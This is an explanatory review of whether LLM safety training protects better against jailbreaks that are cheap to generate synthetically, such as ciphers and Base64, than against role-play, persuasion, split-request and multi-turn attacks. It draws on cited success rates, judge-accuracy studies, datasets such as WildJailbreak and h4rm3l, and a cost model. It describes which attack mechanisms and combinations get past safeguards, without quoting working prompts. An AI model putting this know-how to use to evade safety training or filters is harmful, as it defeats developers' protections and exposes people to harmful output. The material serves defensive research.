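# Why defenses concentrate on attacks that are cheap to generate synthetically

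## What does the hypothesis claim, and about which attacks?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of it about weapons, fraud and other harmful subjects. Developers therefore train them further to refuse certain requests. Users have looked for ways around these refusals since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and developers respond by training on examples of the tricks that worked. Some of these examples come from people, and others are synthetic, meaning that a program or another model generates them in bulk.

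One hypothesis is that models are better protected against attacks that are easy to generate in bulk. A program can put a request into a cipher or scatter typos through it with almost no effort, so training covers these attacks well. Attacks that work through meaning, or that build something harmful out of harmless-looking parts, take more effort to produce, so fewer of them reach the training set and models stay exposed to them. The idea is plausible, but it combines several claims without separating them, and some of its terms, especially "compositional," cover quite different things.

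### Refusals, filters and successful attacks

The further training is called safety training. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, usually by rewarding the answers that human raters or another AI model prefer. When it fails, the model may comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal.

Many deployed systems add a guard classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard. This is a separate model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it judges harmful. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) explains that such classifiers also learn from safety-related examples. A lopsided training set would therefore weaken them in the same way.

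A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safety training or filters should block. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it more exactly. The attacker modifies a request P that the model has learned to refuse, then submits the modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P.

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

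attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ attack attempts graded

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how the answers were graded and how often the same requests get harmful answers without an attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium, point out that studies have no common definition of success. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. The automated judge in this benchmark also passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. Across the eight models tested, 11.08% of requests got a harmful answer without an attack, compared with 18.65% of the same requests under attack.

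### The main families of attack

Researchers mostly classify jailbreaks by how the prompt gets past the safeguards, and classify the kind of harm separately. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) lists five families plus a "mixed technique" category, while Giarrusso and colleagues list seven families. Three groups matter for the hypothesis.

- **Encoding attacks** change the written form of a request and keep its meaning. Ciphers belong here, as do deliberate misspellings, look-alike characters and Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits.
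- **Semantic attacks** use ordinary language. The attacker gives the model a role to play, presents the request as fiction or research, claims authority, applies emotional pressure, or simply rewords the request until it sounds innocent.
- **Compositional attacks** combine parts, in one of three ways described below.

Some jailbreaks don't fit well into any of these. Optimization programs can find strings of odd-looking text that make a model comply. Very long prompts can give a model a large number of fabricated examples of bad behavior, and some instructions restrict the form of the reply so tightly that they leave little room for a refusal.

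The boundaries between these categories are also less firm than the list suggests. Paraphrase, for example, is hard to place. Giarrusso and colleagues classify it as encoding and obfuscation. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), which presents the taxonomy behind the MLCommons benchmark, groups it with typos under "perturbation". Under the definitions above, it is a semantic attack, because a defense has to recognize the meaning rather than an odd spelling. Success rates for "obfuscation" may therefore cover different attacks in different studies, and comparing them requires checking which attacks each figure includes.

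An attack's mechanism is separate from how it was produced. Rawat and colleagues deliberately exclude from their classification whether a person or an algorithm wrote the prompt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, records this separately, along with how varied the resulting prompts are. The hypothesis assumes that encodings are cheap to produce and semantic attacks are expensive, but this is not always true. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a model on 100 harmful requests paired with disguised versions from public datasets. The disguises came from PAIR, a program in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Programs can therefore generate role-play and hypothetical framings too, though this does not establish what they cost once someone has checked them for quality.

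### Three meanings of "compositional"

*JailBound* (2026), a jailbreak evaluation, uses "compositional" for any attack that mixes several tactics, including tactics spread over a conversation. The MLCommons taxonomy's "composition and ordering" family covers only how an attacker arranges material inside a single message. It excludes attacks that span a conversation and prompts that mix techniques with no dominant one. *JailBound*'s definition of a compositional attack is therefore close to what the MLCommons family excludes.

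The first is *stacked transformations*, in which the attacker applies several techniques to the same request. Stacking encodings takes little effort, because a program that can apply one transformation can apply a second to the output. Ten transformations already give ninety ordered pairs, and the number of possible stacks soon outgrows any training set. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can get through in combination. If so, a developer could write a short script to generate the missing examples, so difficulty would do little to explain their absence from the training data.

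In a *split request*, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces that look harmless and has the model put them together. How hard this attack is to generate depends on what gets split. Cutting a sensitive word into fragments is mechanical, but dividing a harmful project into questions that each look innocent takes some understanding of the project.

In a *conversation that builds up*, the attacker starts with something benign and escalates over several turns, often by referring back to the model's own replies. *JailMeter* (2026) lists this separately from splitting a request over several turns, although both need a dialogue. The distinction is useful because an escalating attack depends on what the model says, which makes it harder to produce in advance and in bulk than a split request, whose pieces can be written before the conversation starts. Of the three senses, this one and the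 splitting of whole projects fit the description of an attack that is hard to generate synthetically.

Real attempts usually fall into more than one category. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian language model, and most of the conversations needed more than one label.

### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning behind the hypothesis goes back to *Jailbroken*, in which Wei and colleagues asked why safety training fails and proposed two failure modes.

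They call the first *competing objectives*. A model learns to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One of their attacks was an instruction to begin the reply with agreeable words. Models normally follow harmless instructions of that kind, and a refusal is unlikely to come after an agreeable opening. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of requests under this attack, but to only 6% when the prescribed opening was a neutral greeting.

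The second is *mismatched generalization*. A model's initial training text is far larger and more varied than its safety training, so the model learns abilities that safety training does not cover. Base64 was the leading example. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read it, and had probably seen few or no examples of refusing a request written in it. The most effective Base64 attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 34% of requests. The rate for the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was 3%, but only because it mostly could not read the text; the researchers marked 91% of its replies as unclear. This kind of vulnerability can therefore appear as models improve.

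Wei and colleagues also concluded that a guard classifier less capable than the model it protects may fail to recognize an encoded request that the model can read. Researchers still use the two failure modes as categories. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports a separate safety score for each, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them.

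The hypothesis builds on mismatched generalization, the idea from Wei and colleagues that safety training covers less than the full range of a model's abilities. It adds a guess that the cost of generating attacks determines what the training covers. Wei and colleagues did not make that claim, and their best-known case suggests the opposite.

That case is Claude v1.3, which Anthropic released in April 2023. Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on it and on the two OpenAI models, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own testing, and graded the answers by hand. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play, and they report that every role-play attack on it failed, although their results table shows that one prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site worked on 9% of requests. The most popular role-play prompt at the time got harmful answers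 to 75% of requests from GPT-4 and to none from Claude. But the best Base64 attack worked on Claude 38% of the time, and combinations of simple techniques reached 84%. At least one attack succeeded for every one of the 32 requests.

So the family that Anthropic had covered was a semantic one, and an encoding was among the attacks that got through. These results don't show how current models behave, and they rest on an inference about Anthropic's training, which outsiders could not inspect. But they show that a developer can cover a semantic family well when it sets out to. The protection may have been shallow, since Claude refused even a harmless control request inside the same role-play prompts, as if it had learned to recognize the wrapping. Results also differed between encodings. Base64 often worked on Claude, but swapping letters for similar-looking digits and symbols never did.

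### Four claims to test separately

The hypothesis breaks down as follows.

1. Training data is concentrated on attack families that are cheap to produce.
2. Models resist those families better than they resist others.
3. Low production cost is the reason.
4. The protection does not spread to other families.

The practical warning that models remain exposed to semantic and compositional attacks depends mostly on claim 2, but the explanation depends on all four claims. For example, if claim 4 were false, a training set full of ciphers would do little harm, because what the model learned from them would carry over to other attacks.

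Claim 1 is about counts, and it would be false if developers' training sets contained at least as many role-play and persuasion attacks as ciphers and typos. There is already some reason to doubt it. In the MLCommons taxonomy, Maple and colleagues warn that well-publicized styles such as role-play tend to dominate informal collections of attacks, and that encodings may be underrepresented. Those collections are used for testing, though, and may not resemble developers' training data. People also seem to prefer semantic attacks when they choose their own. In the student exercise, role-play and fictional framings appeared in 51% of 1,364 conversations and encodings in about 10%. A training set collected from people would probably also contain more semantic attacks, so whether Claim 1 holds depends heavily on how much of the training data is synthetic.

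Testing claim 2 requires trying different attack families on the same models, with the same underlying requests and the same grader. If encodings succeeded as often as semantic attacks, that would count against the claim. In the MLCommons benchmark, average rates of harmful answers were between 12.0% and 14.9% for encodings and small text changes and 35.7% for role-play and templates, which is the order the claim predicts. But a rate can also be low because the model cannot decode the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with Base64 showed, and not because it has learned to refuse. Maple and colleagues say their low encoding figures may reflect this. Support for claim 2 therefore has to come from models that demonstrably understand the encoded text.

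Claim 3, about cause, is the hardest to establish because other explanations predict much the same pattern. Few harmless users write in cipher, so a developer can have a model refuse ciphered requests without annoying many people, but refusing all role-play would annoy many more. Some attacks are also easier to spot. Rawat and colleagues note that elaborate role-play prompts are often easier for classifiers to detect because of their distinctive language and format. An attack's fame may also matter, and would explain Claude v1.3 better than ease of synthetic generation does.

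If a cheap family of attacks stayed effective, or models resisted an expensive one well, that would be evidence against cost as the cause. The MLCommons results include a possible example of the first. Attacks that place a request inside a structured format, such as a data file, reached 32.8%, and a program can produce them as easily as it produces typos. Better evidence would come from training a model on equal numbers of examples from each family. If it still resisted encodings better, the number of examples could not explain the difference. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that role-play prompts were cheap in 2023, since one fixed text works for any request. But cost has to be measured independently, because if "cheap" comes to mean whatever developers happened to cover, no result could disprove claim 3.

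Claim 4 would be wrong if training on encodings alone also made a model more resistant to persuasion or to split requests. A test of this has to include harmless requests, because a model that had become more likely to refuse any request would also appear to have generalized. In a later experiment, reported in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt, and it became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. These were all varieties of one attack, so in that case the protection did not generalize even within it.

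## What makes an attack cheap to turn into training data?

Testing claim 3 requires a measure of cost. Encodings and fixed role-play prompts cost almost the same to write. The larger differences are in what it costs a developer to find out whether a prompt is worth training on.

Producing a usable training example takes four kinds of work. The developer must first write a candidate prompt. It must then confirm that the prompt is still a harmful request, because a model trained to refuse harmless ones will over-refuse. It must also confirm that the prompt works on some model, since training on a prompt that every model already refuses adds little. Finally, it must check that the prompt differs from the examples it already has, because a thousand near-copies may add no more protection than a handful.

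Rejected candidates cost money too, so the figure that matters is

price per usable example = cost to write and check one candidate ÷ share of candidates that pass

If writing and checking a candidate example costs a tenth of a cent, each usable example costs one cent when one candidate in ten passes and ten cents when one in a hundred passes.

### Why an encoding keeps its label

Suppose a developer has 1,000 requests that people have already labeled harmful, and a program puts each of them into a cipher. The cipher doesn't change what the requests mean, so the labels still apply. The program can do the same to 1,000 harmless requests to produce ciphered examples that the model should answer, and nobody has to read either set of ciphered requests.

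Rewording a harmful request may change its meaning and so remove the harm. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that act on the incoming prompt, notes that "For a semantic attack, the attack is the meaning." After a few rounds of softening, a request for help with a crime can become a question about how such crimes happen, which a model ought to answer. *JailMeter* reports this kind of drift. It regraded 11 published attacks and found that several did much worse than first reported, mostly those that restate a request, break it up or rewrite it repeatedly. The target model often replied willingly, but its reply did not fulfil the original request.

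Paraphrases of an attack can drift from its harmful intent, but they don't always. *Breaking the Assumptions* also tested a defense that rewords each prompt several times to try to break the attack. Semantic attacks got through in 16% of 1,200 conversations, slightly more than the 13.3% without the defense, so the rewordings evidently left much of the harmful intent in place. A developer with one confirmed semantic attack can therefore probably produce usable paraphrases of it with little effort. But close paraphrases add little variety, and looser ones are presumably more likely to drift, so a more varied set would need more checking.

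Encoding a prompt doesn't change its label, but the example is useless if the model can't read the encoded text, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64. A program can easily check for this by encoding harmless sentences, asking the model to decode them and comparing the results with the originals.

Some compositional attacks are harder to label and check than others. A prompt altered by stacked transformations keeps its label as long as every step preserves the meaning. When a request is split into pieces, the label belongs to the whole set, and a model trained to refuse each piece would refuse many innocent questions. An attack that builds up over a conversation takes the most work to check, because the developer has to rerun it for each new model and judge the whole transcript. Judges also disagree about these attacks. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two recent judge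 models gave success rates about 30% apart for two of the models under attack.

### What judging costs and how often it goes wrong

Checking a reworded attack means judging whether the request is still harmful and whether the answer gives real help with it. Human graders for *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a test of models on financial crime and misconduct, counted an attack as successful only if both were true. Most published error rates cover only the judgment of the answer, so there is less evidence about how often the request is mislabeled.

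Automated judging costs very little. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen et al., 2025) compared automated judges with human labels on 11,100 model replies. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.76 at about $0.0009 per judgment, at summer 2025 prices. A smaller open model, set up as a debate between a critic, a defender and a judge, reached 0.73 for less than half as much. The cheapest option, a version of Llama Guard, cost about $0.00001 per judgment and agreed with people no better than chance.

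Human readers cost far more. Two minutes of a reader's time at $30 an hour costs $1. Requests about chemistry or medicine may need a specialist, and *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to test judge models, cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Two minutes at that rate costs about $17.

Whether a developer can rely on a small model to judge attacks is disputed. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) asked three small models to say yes or no to whether an attack had worked. For a program that rewrites requests persuasively, the success rates were 0%, 2% and 64%, depending on the judge. For an attack that optimizes strings of odd-looking text, they ranged from 6% to 88%. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in attack success, since the judge model also steered the attack and each figure comes from a separate run. But some judgments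 were clearly wrong. For example, when a model was asked how to exploit hacked devices and instead gave advice on investigating a break-in, a judge scored the attack as successful.

The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) look even worse. The paper collected 6,642 human labels on answers from several common attacks and found that standard judges did little better than chance. But the sample was hard, because an earlier judge had already flagged every answer in it as harmful, which left out the flat refusals that judges usually get right.

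Other studies find automated judges fairly dependable. The judge in *FinSafetyBench* matched the human majority on about 93.6% of answers and wrongly counted 4.2% of failed attacks as successes. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests persuasive attacks in Indian languages, reports kappas between 0.81 and 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. So automated judges can score some semantic attacks reliably. The studies probably disagree partly because they sampled different kinds of answers, since *FinSafetyBench* included failed attacks as well as apparent successes.

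Even a good judge is a poor filter when few candidate attacks work. At the rates in *FinSafetyBench*, a judge catches 91.5% of successful attacks and wrongly passes 4.2% of failures. If half of all candidates work, about 4% of those the judge accepts will be failed attacks. If only one in ten works, 29% will be. A developer who searches widely for new semantic attacks will usually be closer to the second case.

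Better judging takes more computation. The *JailMeter* judge removes irrelevant material from an answer before deciding, and it was right on 97% of a difficult set of 330 answers, compared with 29% to 81% for rival methods. It needed about ten model calls and 54 seconds per answer, although its developers then trained a small model that took one call and 19 seconds and lost little accuracy. Davis and colleagues have a model infer, from the answer alone, what request it would satisfy, and then compare that with the real request. This method takes at least seven calls. It reduced the 82-point spread between judges to 12 points but missed many real successes.

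Bad labels also make the trained classifier less accurate. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) trained guard classifiers entirely on synthetic examples, keeping each one only if its label survived a debate in which one model defended it and two others judged it. Accuracy on human-labeled test cases was 85% with the debate and 58% without it. Letting a single model criticize and revise its own examples did not help (53%). The drop might be smaller for jailbreaks, because these classifiers enforced narrow rules, such as not giving health advice, and the generator deliberately wrote borderline cases, which are easy to mislabel. Still, the result suggests that checking labels is worth the effort for semantic examples, while encoded examples can safely skip the check because their labels are not in doubt.

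Someone still has to grade a model's answer to learn whether an encoding works on it, and attacks that are easy to generate can exploit an error-prone grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested an attack that keeps submitting randomly misspelled versions of a request until a judge reports a success. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the judge's errors. The MLCommons team left one attack out of its benchmark because graders could not judge the results.

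### A budget for two attack families

The author created the model below to illustrate how much a difference in price could matter. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real developer.

Suppose that training on n examples from a family leaves an attack success rate of

success = exp(−n/k)

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to spend on training a model against two families of attacks, encoded and semantic. A usable training example costs $0.01 for encoded attacks and $1 for semantic ones. Attacks in each family start with a 100% success rate, and every 1,000 examples from that family cut the rate to about 37% of its previous level. Training on one family doesn't lower the success rate of the other.

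One more example lowers a family's success rate by roughly success ÷ k. One more dollar buys 1 ÷ price examples, so it lowers the rate by success ÷ (price × k). A developer that wants the lowest average success rate, with both families weighted equally, moves money toward whichever family gives the larger reduction per dollar. It stops when the two reductions are equal, which happens when

semantic success ÷ encoded success = (semantic price × k) ÷ (encoded price × k)

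where each k belongs to its own family. In other words, the ratio of the remaining success rates equals the ratio of price times k. Here price times k is 1,000 for semantic attacks and 10 for encodings, so semantic attacks will end up succeeding 100 times as often.

A hundredfold gap means that the developer buys 1,000 × ln(100), or about 4,605, more encoded examples than semantic ones. With $1,000 to spend, at $0.01 per encoded example and $1 per semantic example, the developer buys about 5,550 encoded examples and 944 semantic ones. Encoded attacks then succeed 0.4% of the time, and semantic attacks 39%.

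The developer spent 94% of its money on semantic attacks, even though this training set has almost six encoded examples for every semantic one. Someone who looked only at the training set might conclude that the developer had ignored semantic attacks. The encoded examples cost about $55 in total, and spending that money on more semantic examples instead would have reduced the success rate of semantic attacks only from 39% to 37%.

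An attacker who can choose will use the family of attacks the model is less protected against, so the developer might prefer to minimize the worst case. That means training on about 990 examples of each kind, which gives both a success rate of about 37%. This barely changes the semantic rate but raises the encoded rate from 0.4% to 37%. Weighting the average by how often people use each attack also makes little difference. If semantic attacks were five times as common as encoded ones, roughly the ratio the Italian student exercise found between role-play and encodings, they would still succeed 38% of the time under the best plan.

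A developer with less than $46 would spend it all on encodings, where each dollar does more good, and would buy no semantic examples. Beyond the first $46, about 99 cents of every extra dollar goes to the semantic family. Reducing the success rate of semantic attacks to 5% would cost a total of about $3,070.

If semantic examples instead cost $0.05 each, the developer could afford about 16,400 of them, and both success rates would fall to practically zero. That price is plausible. Two automated judgments at the GPT-4o rate cost about $0.002, so judging would add about two cents to each usable example even if only one candidate in ten passed. Automated attackers have also been making the prompts cheaper to generate.

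But k may differ between the two families. A single cipher works in much the same way on every request, whereas a model may need examples of each of the many ways to persuade or mislead. If the semantic family needs k = 20,000, price times k is again 1,000, and the 39% figure returns.

| Case | Encoded examples | Semantic examples | Encoded success | Semantic success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average, semantic price $1 | 5,550 | 944 | 0.4% | 39% |
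| Lowest worst case, semantic price $1 | 990 | 990 | 37% | 37% |
| Lowest average, semantic price $0.05 | 18,000 | 16,400 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Lowest average, semantic price $0.05 and k = 20,000 | 5,550 | 18,900 | 0.4% | 39% |

The first and last rows have the same success rates, although the first training set is mostly encoded and the last is more than three-quarters semantic. So the number of semantic examples in a training set does not prove that a defense neglects semantic attacks or protects against them. For claim 3, the cost of each example is therefore too narrow an explanation on its own. A defense can stay vulnerable to a family of attacks because each example is expensive or because the family is so varied that training needs many examples, and an outsider cannot tell which from the success rates.

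There is some evidence that variety matters in practice. Mazza and Levi had a model list the ways cases under a rule could differ, then generated examples from that list. Accuracy rose as they used more of the list, quickly at first and then more slowly. The exponential curve is still a guess, though. In a real model, attack success might level off well above zero, and then no number of examples would eliminate it.

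### When attackers combine techniques

Variety is greatest when attackers can stack techniques. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze this case mathematically in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*. They define a "skill" as any technique that can hide a harmful intent, such as role-play, metaphor or a language with little training data. Combining skills corresponds to stacked transformations. The analysis doesn't deal separately with split requests or conversations that build up.

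In the game, an attacker starts with a harmful intent, picks a set of skills and writes a prompt that hides the intent. The model answers, and a filter checks both the prompt and the answer. The attacker wins if the filter doesn't block the exchange.

The main result depends on four assumptions. First, the defender has a fixed budget of effort, c, to divide among all pairings of an intent with a skill combination, and one unit fully covers one pairing. Second, every answer that gets through is equally useful to the attacker. Third, the attacker knows and uses the combination that the filter catches least often for each intent. Fourth, as in the budget model, effort spent on one combination doesn't help defend against any other.

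Wu and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing its plan. Since the attacker always goes for the weakest combination, any extra effort on the others is wasted, and the defender does best to spread its effort evenly. It also does best to spend everything on the most common intent. With N possible combinations, and with p as the share of attacks that have the most common intent, the attacker's success rate is

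success = 1 − (c ÷ N) × p

The attacker's advantage comes from N, the number of possible skill combinations, which grows much faster than the number of skills. In the simplest case, all attackers want the same thing (p = 1), there are ten skills, and the defender can cover ten combinations. If attackers use one skill at a time, the defender covers everything and the success rate is zero. If they combine two skills, there are 45 possible pairs and the success rate rises to 78%. With three skills, there are 120 possible sets and the rate rises to 92%.

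Every combination in this game costs the same to cover, so stacked attacks could remain uncovered even if examples of them were as cheap as any others. This explanation differs from the one in the hypothesis. Price still affects how soon the problem appears. Examples of 45 pairs cost almost nothing, but a hundred skills taken five at a time give about 75 million combinations, and one example of each would cost about $750,000 even at a cent apiece.

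The experiments support the theory only in part. Wu and colleagues built an attacker that tries many combinations and concentrates on the weak points it finds. Against GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, the share of attempts that passed the filter and gave some help rose from 20% with a list of two skills to 31% with five and 45% with ten. Using pairs of skills raised it only to 50%, even though there are many more pairs than single skills. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with human experts 89% of the time.

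The gain may be small partly because stacking skills also makes the answers less useful to the attacker. Wu and colleagues assume this in a more realistic version of the game, since the attacker has to extract the information from the metaphor or story. There is then a best number of skills to combine, and a defender can largely ignore very elaborate stacks. Wu and colleagues also show that extra defensive effort brings diminishing returns, and they propose countering the attacker's advantage by returning harmless answers that look like successes, so that the attacker concentrates on a false weak point. In theory, the result then no longer depends on N, but this works only if the attacker cannot tell that the answers are useless.

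The most important assumption is that defending against one combination gives no protection against any other. If work on each pair also protected fully against four others, covering all 45 pairs would take only as much effort as covering nine, and a defender able to cover ten would stop them all. There is some reason to expect such carry-over, since *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, an analysis of 32 attack papers, found that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones.

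## Which attacks do public datasets and safety training sets contain?

Public datasets usually contain more role-play and persuasion than ciphers and typos, the opposite of what we would expect if Claim 1 were true. There is much less evidence about the largest developers' training data.

### How to measure coverage

To analyze a dataset's coverage, the analyst chooses a classification of attacks, assigns each example to a family, counts the examples in each family, and measures how similar the examples are.

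The result depends on how the analyst classifies attacks. An analyst who grouped paraphrase with typos, as the MLCommons taxonomy does, would report fewer semantic attacks. The analyst also has to decide what counts as an attack. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), who present a family of guard classifiers in *JavelinGuard*, object to the jailbreak label that a public test set gives a harmless question about translating a novel. The question's only suspicious feature is an instruction to override earlier requests. Rawat and colleagues take a broader view and argue that an input filter should block any attempted attack, including attempts that would have failed.

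Assigning examples to families takes people a long time, and models do it badly. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques used in successful attacks from their student exercise. On average, it named 22% of the families that human annotators assigned, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. This task was harder than ordinary labeling because GPT-5 did not see the final answer and had to predict which techniques would succeed. Still, a coverage count based on a model's labels needs checking by hand.

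To measure resemblance, a program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. It then compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Averaging these values shows what counting alone would not, because a high average within a group indicates repetition and a low average between groups indicates that the groups really differ.

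Rawat and colleagues found that public datasets differ a lot from one another, while the prompts within each are much alike. In one dataset of prompts that try to cancel a model's instructions, many begin with almost the same phrase, so a classifier trained on them might learn to recognize only that phrase. When the researchers pooled the datasets and regrouped the prompts by attack family, the prompts within each group became more alike, which suggests that the families reflect real differences in the text.

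### What the common datasets contain

Rawat and colleagues also assigned 19 datasets commonly used to train or test guard classifiers to the families in their taxonomy. Seven of the datasets contain only harmless prompts. The other twelve break down as follows:

| Main content | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, with no disguise | 6 |
| Role-play, persuasion and similar tactics | 4 |
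| Strings of odd-looking text found by optimization | 1 |
| Several kinds of attack | 1 |
| Encodings | 0 |
| Very long prompts | 0 |

The absence of encodings is striking because the researchers define that family broadly, to include ciphers, typos, rare languages, split requests and requests hidden in data formats.

Each dataset has only one label, so a set labeled as something else could contain a few ciphers, and the mixed set may well contain some. The counts also ignore the size of each dataset. Still, the table contradicts claim 1 about as clearly as such a rough count can. It also shows a larger imbalance, since half of the sets with harmful prompts consist of plain requests and contain almost no jailbreaks.

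Two datasets in the same family can still be very different. Llama Guard 2 flagged 81% of the prompts in one of the role-play and persuasion sets but only 3% in another, which came from jailbreaks that users had shared online. Part of the reason is probably that Llama Guard judges harmful subject matter, and a jailbreak template may contain little of that until someone adds a request. Having examples of a family in the training data clearly helped. A small classifier that the researchers trained on most of these datasets caught 99% of the first set and 82% of the second, but it also flagged 29% of a set of harmless prompts written to look dangerous, while Llama Guard 2 flagged none of them.

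### What the usual labels leave out

Many other datasets are hard to include in a coverage analysis because their labels record the kind of harm, not the technique. A prompt labeled "weapons" could have used a cipher or a story. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that guard classifiers built around such labels have particular trouble with attacks that build up over a conversation. The early turns look innocent, so there is no harm to label until the attack is nearly complete.

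They also found few public dialogues with technique labels. The two sets they name, SafeDialBench and Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, each distinguish seven techniques. A third set, CoSafe, contains dialogues that GPT-4 wrote, labeled only as harmful or harmless. These synthetic conversations do not adapt to the model under attack. Languages other than English have even less coverage. The Italian material available before the student exercise consisted of single messages labeled by harm.

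Jailbreaks that combine several methods are also hard to count. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, a survey of attacks and defenses, complain that earlier surveys had no clear way to classify them. An analyst who files a role-play prompt written in cipher only under role-play will undercount encoded attacks.

Better labels may also help with defense. Without the taxonomy developed by Giarrusso and colleagues, GPT-5 recognized 66% of 91 successful attacks as jailbreak attempts. With it, GPT-5 recognized 78%.

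### Mass-producing semantic attacks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a method for generating semantic attacks in bulk by having a model recombine tactics that real users have tried. This counts against the simple form of the hypothesis, which assumes that such attacks are hard to generate in bulk.

The researchers started with two public logs of conversations between people and chatbots. They selected single-turn conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics, including role-play, moral justification and irrelevant distractions. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones. It recorded about 105,000 uses of a tactic, which a program grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

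A model produces a new attack by rewriting a plain harmful request to use a random selection of tactics. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or are no longer harmful. They automate the check that makes semantic examples more work to produce than encodings. In a test on one open model, removing both classifiers raised the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack from 2.5 to 3.6, so drift slowed the attacks without making them impractical.

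With the classifiers in place, the method needed between 2.4 and 2.8 attempts on average for four open models, and 8.6 for GPT-4. Semantic attacks are cheap even at the GPT-4 figure, which is close to the one-in-ten success rate at which automated judging would add about two cents to the price of each example.

The researchers used the method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. It contains 82,728 jailbreaks and 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The rest are plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. Each jailbreak combines two to seven tactics, so the jailbreaks are also stacked transformations, though mostly semantic ones.

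Training on these examples made the model much harder to jailbreak. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on general instructions, with and without 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. New jailbreaks made by the same method as the dataset succeeded 71% of the time without the extra examples and 1.7% with them. That test favors the dataset, because the attacks came from the same source as the training data. Better evidence of protection comes from a separate set of jailbreak prompts written by people, on which the success rate fell from 66% to 14%.

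A model trained only on the harmful half of the data refused 54% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on both halves. A developer therefore needs both harmful semantic examples and harmless lookalikes, but a model can write both.

For this varied family of attacks, as few as 2,000 safety examples made a noticeable difference, but it took up to 60,000 to bring the average score for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones above 95%. The 5,688 tactics can form about 16 million pairs, before counting larger combinations, so most of the test attacks probably used combinations that the model had never seen in training. If so, protection carried over from one combination to another, contrary to the assumption in Wu and colleagues' theoretical game.

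A defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that the tactics came from people. The method recombines what users have already tried, so a really new form of persuasion would have to come from somewhere else. But this leads to a different hypothesis, that defenses lag behind on new tactics of any family.

The researchers used only single-turn conversations, which excluded attacks that build up over several turns. They probably also lost many encoded prompts, because the moderation filter and the small model may have been unable to read them. The shortage of encodings would then be unrelated to how easy they are to generate.

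Older public safety data had little of either kind. In samples of 500 prompts from each of three earlier training sets, GPT-4 found about two tactics per prompt, compared with more than six in prompts from real users. This overstates the difference somewhat, because the user prompts had already been filtered for successful attacks. The total numbers of distinct tactics are even less comparable, since the sample of user prompts was more than 30 times as large as each of the others. But the low number of tactics per prompt agrees with Rawat and colleagues' finding that much public data consists of plain harmful requests.

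### Datasets built by combining techniques

Programs can also combine encodings with semantic tactics. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language in which each attack is a chain of text transformations, such as ciphers, translation, role-play and persuasive rewriting. Starting from 22 published attacks, a model wrote 15,891 new ones, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. Attacks with more transformations generally succeeded more often.

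The count of successful attacks is rough. The researchers tried each attack on only five requests during the search, so a 40% success rate could mean two successes. The automated judge also agreed with human consensus on only 78% of a sample of answers. Even so, the dataset shows that a single program can produce encodings, semantic attacks and mixtures of the two.

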